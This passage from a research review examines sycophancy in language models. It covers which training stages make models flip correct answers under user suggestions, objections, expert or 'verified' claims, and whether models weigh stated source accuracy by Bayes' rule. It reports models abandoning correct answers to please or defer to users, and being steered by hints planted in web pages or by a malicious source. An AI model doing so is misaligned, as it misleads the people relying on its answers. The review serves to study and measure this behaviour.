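| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Weight rises if suggestions in the tasks tend to be right, and falls if they tend to be wrong | No new discount, though an existing one may persist |

Reward cannot fully explain sycophancy, because some of it appears before preference training. Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint they tested did so to some extent, including those with only supervised fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning.

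The best test of the moral account is to train two models that differ only in whether their preference pairs include safety data, then give both models the same true claims, attributed to respectable and disreputable experts. If both models discount the disreputable experts' claims equally, the safety pairs did not cause the discount.

Neither account predicts that training will reduce the log-odds difference between an expert and a stranger. Under the central hypothesis, that difference must shrink for models to give too little weight to credibility. Rewarding models equally for following either source would leave it unchanged. It would shrink only if raters rewarded following the stranger more than following the expert, perhaps because they dislike answers that appeal to credentials.

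## What changes between the pretrained model and the released assistant?

A base model already gives more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly keeps that order. It also makes the model much more confident in its own answers and more likely to back down when a user objects, and it changes how much weight the model gives some sources. Researchers disagreed for years about where these behaviours come from, partly because they measured different things.

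### Lead, push and flip rate

The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that change to a wrong answer someone suggests. It depends on the lead and the push. The lead is how strongly, in log-odds, a model prefers its own answer to the suggested one before it sees a source's claim. The push is how much the claim reduces that lead. An answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

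Suppose a model has a lead of 2, so its own answer is about seven times as probable as the suggested one. A professor's claim with a push of 2.5 changes the lead to −0.5, and the answer flips. A more confident model has a lead of 6, so its own answer is about 400 times as probable as the suggested one. The professor's claim has a push of 4 on this model, which reduces the lead to 2, so the model keeps its answer. Only the first model's change counts toward the flip rate, even though the claim moved the second model further.

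We should compare the push with the Bayesian standard. The formula for four-option questions gives 2.5 as the right push for a source with about 80% accuracy, and 4 for one with about 95%.

### Base models already rank sources

Yao and colleagues measured leads and pushes in 13 checkpoints from five lineages (a lineage is a base model and the models trained from it). The lineages were OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and all the models had seven or eight billion parameters. The Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 lineages share the Llama 3.1 base model.

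The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets covering general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions. The researchers asked each question first on its own and then with one sentence added before it. Each of the 40 sentences they used named the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another. Some sentences attributed the answer to a professor who specialises in the topic, and others to the user, a note on a desk, or a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time".

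To test whether post-training reorders the sources, Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs of sentences and checked which sentence in each pair had the larger push. The base model and its released descendant agreed in 196 of 200 cases (ten pairs in five lineages on four datasets).

That number is limited evidence about credibility, because only one of the ten comparisons sets a credible source (the professor) against an unreliable one (the stranger who is usually wrong). Of the other nine, three compare a claim with a bare mention of the option, two compare weak and strong wording from the user, two compare "said" with "insisted", and two compare an insistent user with the professor. The result is still good evidence that post-training keeps the broad order of the sentences.

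The order isn't entirely sensible either. An insistent user pushed the models more than the professor did, although insisting is no sign of expertise. No sentence pushed a model away from the option that the sentence named, even when the source was almost always wrong and its claim should have counted against that option.

In the base models, the differences between sources were small. The unreliable stranger had about the same push as a bare mention of the option, and the professor's push was larger by about 1. If a bare mention counts as no evidence, a difference of about 1 is the right weight for a source that is correct slightly less than half the time. Professors are presumably correct more often than that on questions in their own field, so the base models gave them too little weight.

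### Post-training increases leads

Post-training had its clearest effect on the lead of each model's answer over its second choice. Yao and colleagues found that it made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy rose by a few points at most on three of the datasets and by up to 17 points on the one about misconceptions. The released models typically assigned their answers a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy.

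In OLMo 2, leads grew at every stage. In Tülu 3, they grew during supervised fine-tuning and preference training (here DPO) but did not change during the final reinforcement learning. Training on example answers or on preference pairs can therefore make a model more confident.

When the researchers sorted each model's questions by lead, the lead grew several-fold between the groups, but the push of "I think the answer is B" differed by a factor of two or three at most. A model's overall flip rate therefore mainly reflects the size of its leads. Released models had larger leads than their base models, so they flipped less even though the same sentence pushed them at least as much. Larger leads also protect wrong answers, so a low flip rate can mean that a model is hard to correct.

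De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with two options, the right answer and a plausible wrong one, and tested 13 kinds of social pressure. On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without pressure, the flip rate was 23.3% for base models and 16.3% for post-trained models. The median lead was 10.75 larger after post-training.

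Pressure also moved the finished models further than their base models, by 2.67 in log-odds at the median and by 3.98 when it came from an expert, another person or a majority. On this scale, post-training made models respond more to other people's claims. They changed their answers less often only because their leads had grown even more.

Part of this may only reflect a change in scale. If training doubled every log-odds value in a model, leads and pushes would both double and the model's probabilities would become more extreme, but its answers would stay the same. De Marez and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each model's figures by the spread of its leads, which was 3.9 times as wide after post-training. The increase in leads remained after this correction, but the difference in pushes was no longer distinguishable from zero.

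The correction is appropriate for predicting when answers flip, because that depends only on the size of the push relative to the lead. The uncorrected push is the right measure for judging whether a model treats evidence correctly, because a source's likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how confident the listener is in general. A model that triples all its log-odds gives a professor three times the weight it did before, which may be too much even if none of its answers change.

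The effect of post-training also depends on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and finished models of the same family and size, measuring each model's flip rate under the pressure that worked best on it. The finished model was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer, and when post-training made a small model less robust, the drop was often large. In these small models, leads grew only modestly while pushes grew more. Results from very small assistants may therefore not apply to large ones.

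### Unreliable strangers and professors

Post-training changed the relative weight of some sources. In every lineage that Yao and colleagues tested, models began to discount the unreliable stranger only after pretraining. The stranger's claim then moved them toward an option less than a bare mention of that option did.

The discount was small in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and in Mistral it depended on the chat format. It was larger in some bigger models. Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, the stranger's claim pushed the 7-billion-parameter model 0.2 less than a bare mention did, and pushed those with 14 to 72 billion parameters 3.6 to 4.3 less. No base model of any size showed a clear discount, so on this point post-training made models more sensitive to credibility.

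The effect on experts varied with the training recipe. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor's push rose from about 1 above a bare mention to between 2 and 4 above. In the two lineages that start from Llama 3.1, it ended roughly where it began, although leads grew there too. The larger credit for experts in the other lineages may be partly a by-product of more extreme probabilities, but the Llama results show that leads can grow without experts gaining credit.

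In the three lineages where the professor's opinion gained influence, the user's own opinion gained about as much. By the Bayesian standard, the professor should have gained more, because the professor is a specialist and the prompt doesn't mention the user's expertise. A reward for following suggestions, described in the previous section, would raise both by a similar amount. But it would also have raised the unreliable stranger's influence, which didn't increase.

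Contrary to the central hypothesis, the professor's advantage over a bare mention disappeared in Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, then returned in the later stages. This is the only case in these experiments where a model clearly lost sensitivity to expertise, and it happened before preference training began. Because the result comes from a single lineage, it shows that such a loss is possible but not that it is typical.

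Larger models also rely more on experts even before post-training. The user's push was 0.5 larger than the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and 0.5 smaller in the largest. Someone who compared a small base model with a large assistant could easily mistake this effect of scale for an effect of training.

### Do base models follow hints at all?

The finding that base models weigh sources contradicts some earlier work. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no such tendency.

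*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) seemed to provide strong evidence that the behaviour comes from post-training. The researchers tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's guess, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, or a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model. Each base model got the same prompts as its finished version. The Llama 3.1 base model flipped on 11 questions, and the finished model on about 5,950. The Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 base models flipped 1% to 4% as often as their finished versions.

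Qwen2.5 was the exception, with about 5,580 flips in the base model and 3,680 in the finished one. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may therefore have already learned some of an assistant's habits, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test that explanation.

To look for traces of the cues inside the other four base models, they also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to predict which questions would make the finished model change its answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.70 on average when the prompt contained a user's guess, and 0.54 on the same questions without the guess. For the other kinds of cue, the scores were 0.54 and 0.52. The base models' activations therefore reflected an explicit suggestion to some extent, even when it didn't change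 their answers.

In October, three of the same researchers, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), revised this account in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They tested six base models in plain text and in chat format, which uses markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives the flip rate on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, finished | Chat format, base | Chat format, finished |
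|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, post-training appears to make four of the six models much more suggestible. In plain text, which both the pretrained and post-trained versions can process, it makes most of them less suggestible. Only OLMo 2 became more suggestible in both formats, and its increase in plain text was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers instead of the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters.

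Giving both models identical prompts puts the base model at a disadvantage when the format is unfamiliar to it. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format even without a cue, and a model can't flip on a question it already gets wrong. This probably explains much of the very low number of flips in the July paper.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the flip rates in the table count only questions the base model got right. In chat format, the Llama 3.1 base model got 40 questions right and didn't follow the cue on any of them. The format itself seems to make a base model less responsive to what a user suggests.

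Yao and colleagues also ran their base models in chat format and found that it made little difference to either leads or pushes. Their prompts began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which makes it obvious that a letter should come next and may have removed most of the difficulty that the chat format caused for base models in the other experiments. The two groups agree on the main point, that base models follow suggestions when the prompt makes clear what to do.

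### How little training it takes

If base models already follow suggestions in plain text, post-training only has to extend this behavior to conversations, and Gupta and colleagues found that this takes very little training. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a misleading cue. In chat format, the model then chose the suggested wrong answer on 86% to 94% of the test prompts. The Tülu 3 checkpoint did so on 80% after supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of writing code produced rates between 81% and 91%.

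These percentages somewhat overstate the effect. The researchers chose questions on which Meta's finished Llama model flips, and the briefly trained models answered only about half of them correctly without a cue. On questions not selected this way, the cue still raised the probability of the suggested answer by about 47 percentage points, the same as in the Tülu 3 checkpoint.

Placing eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question had part of the same effect without any training, but only when the text labeled the user and the assistant. Learning to take the assistant's role therefore seems to be enough to make a model follow the user's suggestions, even if no one rewards agreement. This is an effect of supervised fine-tuning, since these experiments involved no preference pairs.

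The researchers also looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that move information from one place in the text to another. In each of three finished models, they replaced the output of the eight most important heads with what those heads had produced without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the flips, while changing eight random heads reversed at most 8%. They then copied some of the base model's weights for six such heads into Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, and its tendency to follow cues hardly changed. Post-training apparently didn't create these heads, although it may have changed other parts of the network that feed into them.

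### Backing down in conversation

Models respond differently when a user objects after they have answered than when a user makes a suggestion beforehand. Yao and colleagues found that a bare objection ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") shifted the answers of every post-trained checkpoint but rarely those of a base model.

Greater confidence reduced this effect without removing it. Yao and colleagues split each model's correctly answered questions into fifths by the size of the lead. Released models dropped more than half of their correct answers in the fifth with the smallest leads. In the fifth with the largest leads, they still dropped between 6% and 52%, while base models dropped almost none.

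Post-trained models were far more likely to switch to a wrong answer when the user suggested it after they had answered than when the user suggested it beforehand. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, they switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the user said it after the model had answered, they switched on 61% to 100%. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers at each stage of post-training, while Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

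A user who disagrees after seeing the model's answer does provide some evidence, so changing an uncertain answer can be reasonable. But evidence of a given strength should overturn weakly held answers much more often than firmly held ones. If a model abandons both at the same rate, it is complying with the user. (The leads come from the version of the question without a conversation, so a model's confidence at the moment of the objection may have been different.)

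Base models do not always stand firm. Rifo Genadi and colleagues found that base models with three to four billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a challenge that gave no reason. Yao and colleagues could measure only three base models in conversation because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter.

Preference training can make models back down more or less often when challenged, depending on the preference pairs used. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took 1,000 easy questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged the answers in 17 ways. Eleven challenges only said that the answer was wrong or asked whether it was right, and the other six suggested a specific wrong answer.

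| Checkpoint | Gave way when the user named no alternative | Gave way when the user named one |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3, preference training | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3, released | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3, preference training | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, released | 5.3% | 65.7% |

Preference training more than doubled how often Olmo 3 gave way when the user objected without naming an alternative. When the user did name one, preference training had almost no effect, because the model already gave way nearly every time after supervised fine-tuning. Studies that used only one kind of objection would therefore reach very different conclusions about which training stage is responsible, depending on the kind they used.

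The increase in Olmo 3 didn't come from preference pairs that rewarded agreement. A regex search and an automatic rater found only 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and in those pairs the preferred answer never wrongly gave in. Preferred answers also endorsed the user's view slightly less than rejected ones did, as rated by another model. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

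Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In half of the main preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave way to objections 13.6% of the time, and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so the new model seems to have picked up the larger model's tendency to give way along with its better writing.

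To test this, they trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the new models' rates. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the new model gave way 0.6% of the time, compared with more than a third with the original labels. When they retrained Tülu 3 on answers from these two writers, it gave way 27.0% of the time instead of 7.0%.

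Training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers has a larger effect than training on the preferred answers alone. Supervised fine-tuning on just the preferred answers raised Olmo 3's rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that compare answers had at least as large an effect as DPO. No small group of bad examples was responsible, since removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help and about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

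This is strong evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, because the researchers changed the pairs and kept the rest of the training the same. It also weakens the simplest version of the reward account. Raters' preference for agreement may explain sycophancy in some models, but not in one whose training pairs slightly favoured disagreement. Some of the challenges cited an expert, a textbook or research, but the main results average over all the challenges, so they don't show whether preference training changed how much weight the model gives credible sources in particular.

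### The final stage of reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made models more susceptible to misleading cues in the prompt, even though it rewards correct answers. They compared checkpoints before and after this stage in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, using several model sizes and question sets. The effect of the cues grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

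Most of the increases were modest. After reinforcement learning, a cue raised the probability of the suggested answer by 1 to 12 percentage points more than before. The only test without an increase used the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose weights had changed 45 times less during this stage than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. That result is therefore weak evidence about how a longer run would affect a large model.

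Gupta and colleagues measured changes in probability, not log-odds, so a cue could look more powerful because the model's lead had shrunk, even if the cue's push stayed the same. But they found no reliable drop in the models' confidence when no cue was present, and Yao and colleagues found that this stage left Tülu 3's leads unchanged. A larger push is therefore the more likely explanation.

A further experiment suggests that reinforcement learning changed how six middle layers of the network take up information from a user's suggestion. When the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in these layers, the suggestion's effect moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the tasks or rewards caused the change.

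In the tests by Blank and colleagues, the same stage slightly reduced how often Tülu 3 gave way to objections, from 7.0% to 5.3%. The same training can affect a model's response to suggestions in a prompt differently from its response to objections in a conversation, so a developer who tests only one could miss a problem with the other.

### How well can we separate the stages?

The public checkpoints allow a rough attribution. The evidence is best where researchers also changed the training data themselves.

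| Change after pretraining | Stage responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger leads | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 |
| Following suggestions in chat format | Supervised fine-tuning | Training base models on about 200 examples |
| Giving way to objections | Begins with supervised fine-tuning; preference training raises or lowers it | Successive checkpoints, and retraining with different pairs |
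| Stronger effect of cues in the prompt | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Successive checkpoints, and swapped attention patterns |
| Discount for unreliable sources | Unclear | Appears in every lineage and grows through Tülu 3's stages |
| More credit for experts | Unclear | Appears in three of five lineages |

The two changes that matter most for the central hypothesis, in how much weight models give to unreliable sources and to experts, are the hardest to attribute to a particular training stage. Most lineages provide only a base model and a finished one. De Marez and colleagues also compared only these two endpoints, so their larger sample doesn't help separate the stages.

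Even a full set of checkpoints leaves some doubt about what caused a change, because the stages differ in data as well as method, and each starts from the model the previous stage produced. None of these studies gave a base model preference training without supervised fine-tuning first, so we don't know whether preference pairs would have the same effect on a model that hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant.

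Most of the models were also small. The main experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Blank and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and only a few other tests used models with as many as 70 billion. The leading commercial assistants are far more capable, but their developers don't publish intermediate checkpoints, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the stage-by-stage comparisons on them.

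Nearly all the results come from multiple-choice questions, measured by the first letter of the answer, with no reasoning beforehand. When Gupta and colleagues let Tülu 3 reason first, its flip rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, where it could work out the answer again. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 92% to 64%. Reasoning may therefore help least where a model must rely on what others say.

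The heads that explained most flips on multiple-choice questions mattered much less when models answered open-ended questions. Changing the heads' output reversed only 16% of the flips on open-ended questions in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 7% in Llama 3.1.

These experiments described sources by their job, record, confidence, or what they offered in return. None varied a source's moral character while holding its expertise and honesty constant, so they test only the credibility part of the central hypothesis.

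## Do assistants move by the right amount for a source's stated reliability?

It is hard to tell whether a model gives a professor too much weight, because the title doesn't show exactly how often its holder is right. Researchers can instead state the source's accuracy in the prompt and check the model's shift against Bayes' rule. Small open models fail this test badly. Larger models often respond more sensibly, but they vary widely. Several can identify the more accurate of two sources but don't use that knowledge when they choose an answer.

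### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues tested three released models with two to four billion parameters: Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3. Each model answered 800 four-option questions with and without a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", reasoning before each answer. The researchers chose the suggested option whether or not it was correct. The table gives the average shift toward that option in two of the models, and the source accuracy that would justify it under the formula for four options.

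| Source | Shift in Qwen | Accuracy that would justify it | Shift in Gemma | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3.86 | 94% | 3.42 | 91% |
| Dog | 2.40 | 79% | 2.08 | 73% |
| Malicious actor | 0.44 | 34% | 0.44 | 34% |

Both models treated a dog as a source that is right about three times in four. SmolLM3's reasoning on one question included the line "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." A friend's hint had almost the same effect as a dog's, and SmolLM3 ranked the professor above both.

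Some of the dog's influence may come from naming an option in the prompt, or from the model treating the dog's opinion as the user's own. Subtracting the dog's shift from the professor's should remove most of both effects. This leaves about 1.4, the right weight for a source that is correct 58% of the time. That could be reasonable for a professor whose subject the prompt doesn't mention. The clearer error is that every source, however poor, produced a large shift.

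Hints also moved the models further on some questions than on others, and these tended to be the same questions whoever gave the hint. Across questions, the shifts for the dog and the friend correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 in the three models. The right shift for the dog's hint is zero on every question, because a dog knows equally little about all of them.

The prompt described the malicious actor as "trying to mislead you". The models discounted this source heavily, but on average they still moved slightly toward its answer. Someone who knows the right answer and wants to mislead will name a wrong one, so the models should normally move away from the answer it suggests. In some of the reasoning the researchers examined, the model rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent, and in some it treated the suggestion as an instruction.

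Models are more vulnerable to hints on some questions than on others, which an attacker could exploit. Guo and colleagues took wrong answers suggested to Qwen and selected the 20% whose probability rose most after a hint from a friend. A hint from a malicious actor then raised the probability of those answers by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 points for randomly selected answers.

Warnings reduced the shifts but did not eliminate them. When the researchers put the professor's and the dog's hints in a mock web page, the shifts ranged from 2.0 to 3.7. Adding a sentence that told the model the page was untrusted and not to rely on the suggested answer cut the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but all of them remained at about 1 or more.

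### Nine stated accuracies

In the most direct test, Guo and colleagues told each model in the prompt that an independent predictor was correct with a stated probability and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. They tried nine probabilities on 200 questions per model.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
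| 1% | −3.50 | +2.83 | +1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

Qwen's shift for a source with 95% accuracy was almost exactly right, so Qwen would have looked well calibrated if the researchers had tested only that level. But as accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the correct shift rises by 5.89, while Qwen's rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma gave too much weight to poor sources and too little to good ones. Its shift was about right only for a source somewhere between 50% and 75% accurate.

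The results are easiest to interpret when the predictor is always wrong or always right. If it is always wrong, its prediction rules out the option it names, so the models should never choose that option. Both chose it about 49% of the time without the prediction, but with the prediction, Qwen chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 73%. When the predictor was always right, the models should always have chosen its answer, but Qwen did so 96% of the time and Gemma 78%.

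(Some of Qwen's apparent shortfall at 99% may come from the measurement. The researchers counted 200 answers per question, which is too few to register a very large shift in an answer that was already likely. Gemma chose the suggested option only 76% of the time at that level, so this can't explain its shortfall.)

When the prompt explicitly said that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer that a very inaccurate source's prediction of X is also evidence against X.

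A model might reasonably respond less to the stated number if it doubts the prompt's description of the predictor. But only extreme doubt would justify Qwen's shift of 2.0 toward the answer of a predictor described as never right. Qwen would have to think there was a 75% chance that the description was false and the predictor was really right 95% of the time.

### Larger models

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four much more capable models: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and measured how often the model switched to that answer.

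The models correctly gave more weight to sources that seemed more reliable. They adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. They followed experts, reference works, groups of independent sources and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source that seemed more trustworthy.

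The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. This difference is harder to defend, because nothing in the prompts suggested that the user knew more.

If a model agrees with users to please them, it should agree less when they can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on being correct. The user's false belief moved the answers by a similar amount either way. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this in a separate task where it affected their points.

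This is evidence against the idea that the models calculate what will please a particular reader, but rewards for pleasing users may still have helped create the behaviour. Training could have raised the log-odds of whatever the user suggests, and that effect would persist even when there is no reader to please.

Resisting the user does not show good judgment of sources either. In another comparison, the model had initially got half the questions wrong, and on those the prompt suggested the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestions, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but also much harder to correct. It may simply have been more confident in its first answers.

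In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) found sharp differences between models in a similar test. They used 5,000 questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, and asked the models to answer without extended reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed to the source's wrong answer.

| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
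|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

The English questions had up to ten options, so even a source that is only 20% accurate can provide a little evidence for its answer. With ten options, a source that errs at random among the nine wrong ones multiplies the odds of the answer it names by 2.25 if it is 20% accurate, by 9 at 50% and by 81 at 90%. The correct shift in log-odds is about 3.6 larger for a 90% source than for a 20% source, whatever the number of options.

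Qwen3 seems to have ignored the source's stated accuracy, since it followed the least accurate source as often as the most accurate one. The word "expert" changed more of its answers, so this can't be because the rest were too firmly held to change. GPT-5.4 also responded little to stated accuracy, though it followed every source less often than Qwen3 did. Claude and Gemma followed sources much more often as stated accuracy rose, with most of Claude's increase coming between 50% and 90%.

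All four models followed "a subject expert" more often than a source described as 90% accurate, although the margin for Gemma was small. An expert might be right more than 90% of the time, even on questions this hard, and the models may also respond more readily to a familiar word than to a statistic. Pooled across models, the expert changed 41.1% of correct answers, compared with 12.5% for "most people who saw this question". Giving most people less weight is reasonable on specialised questions.

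The smallest percentages in the table may be noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often answers changed to the same wrong option without any source. Results also varied by language. In pooled results for cues naming an expert, a majority, a student or another AI, Claude changed 3.8% of its correct answers in English and 24.0% in Tamil. The English questions differed from those in the other languages, so the gap may not be due to language itself.

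### When is it an error to follow a source to a wrong answer?

A model can weigh the evidence correctly and still follow a reliable source to a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance, answer B 5%, and the other eight options 35% between them. Then a source that is 90% accurate says the answer is B. The model should raise B to 81% and switch, even if A is correct. If the source is only 20% accurate, the model should raise B to about 11% and keep A. A model that began with 99% on A and 0.1% on B should keep A in both cases.

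Gemma's increase from 1% to 59% could therefore be close to ideal for a model that was unsure of many answers, or far too large for one that was confident. We can't tell which from the flip rate alone, so Ravikiran and Vohra say that their results don't establish too much deference. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence available to the model, which isn't told which answer the researchers marked as correct.

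In these tests, the researchers also told models that a source was right 90% of the time, but made it wrong every time in the conditions they measured. Believing the stated reliability could therefore only lower a model's accuracy.

Some designs can show miscalibration without this problem:

- If a source does no better than chance, any shift toward its answer beyond the effect of a bare mention is too large, however confident the model was.
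- If a source is always right, the model should always choose the option it names, and if it is always wrong, the model should never choose that option, whatever the model believed beforehand.
- If the prompt states both the accuracy and how the errors are distributed, researchers can compare the size of the shift with the formula, provided they measure probabilities with and without the claim.
- If the source is right as often as the prompt says over the whole test, a model that uses it well should gain accuracy overall, even though it will sometimes follow the source to a wrong answer.

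The nine-accuracy experiment meets the first three conditions, except that it has no bare mention for comparison. But a mention adds the same amount to the shift at every accuracy, so it can't explain why the shifts rose so little from 5% to 95% accuracy.

### "Verified" sources and confident users

Kumar and Chopra had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words rather than by multiple choice. They then added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. Seven of the models abandoned between 45% (GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5) and 88% (Grok 4.20) of their correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned only 0.6%. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had the smallest effect and the "verified" note had the largest.

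These rates show that a false label can do serious damage, but not that the models weighed the label wrongly. "Verified" implies that someone has checked the answer, so an answer honestly labelled this way should nearly always be right. On open-ended questions, a source's errors may also be spread among many possible wrong answers, so the fact that it gives a particular answer can be very strong evidence for that answer. Gemini's low rate could reflect good judgment or a general reluctance to accept corrections. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give it correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

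Four of the eight models (GPT-OSS, Gemma 4, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20) followed the verified source much more than a user who claimed to be an expert. In GPT-5.4, the source raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user slightly lowered it. In Grok 4.20, the source raised it by 79.6 points and the user by 0.8. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3.1, where the user had 85% and 75% as much effect as the source. OLMo 2 responded to both about equally, and Gemini barely responded to either. Some of the difference may come from how confident the wording was, since the user was only "pretty sure" and the source was "verified".

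Kumar and Chopra also looked for the difference inside the models. For each kind of cue, they calculated the average change it made to a model's activations, called a direction. They then removed that direction and measured how much less often the model gave the suggested wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source made the claim | Change when the user made it |
|---|---|---|---|
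| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing either direction mainly affected the matching cue. The effects overlapped more in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo 2, removing a direction associated with the ordinary assistant role worked as well as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model.

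A second experiment removed the difference in wording by quoting the same claim in each prompt and changing only whether the speaker was named as a verified expert source or the user. The models still favoured the answer more when it came from the expert source. When the researchers left the text the same but changed the activations to resemble those for a user, this difference shrank by 55% to 61%.

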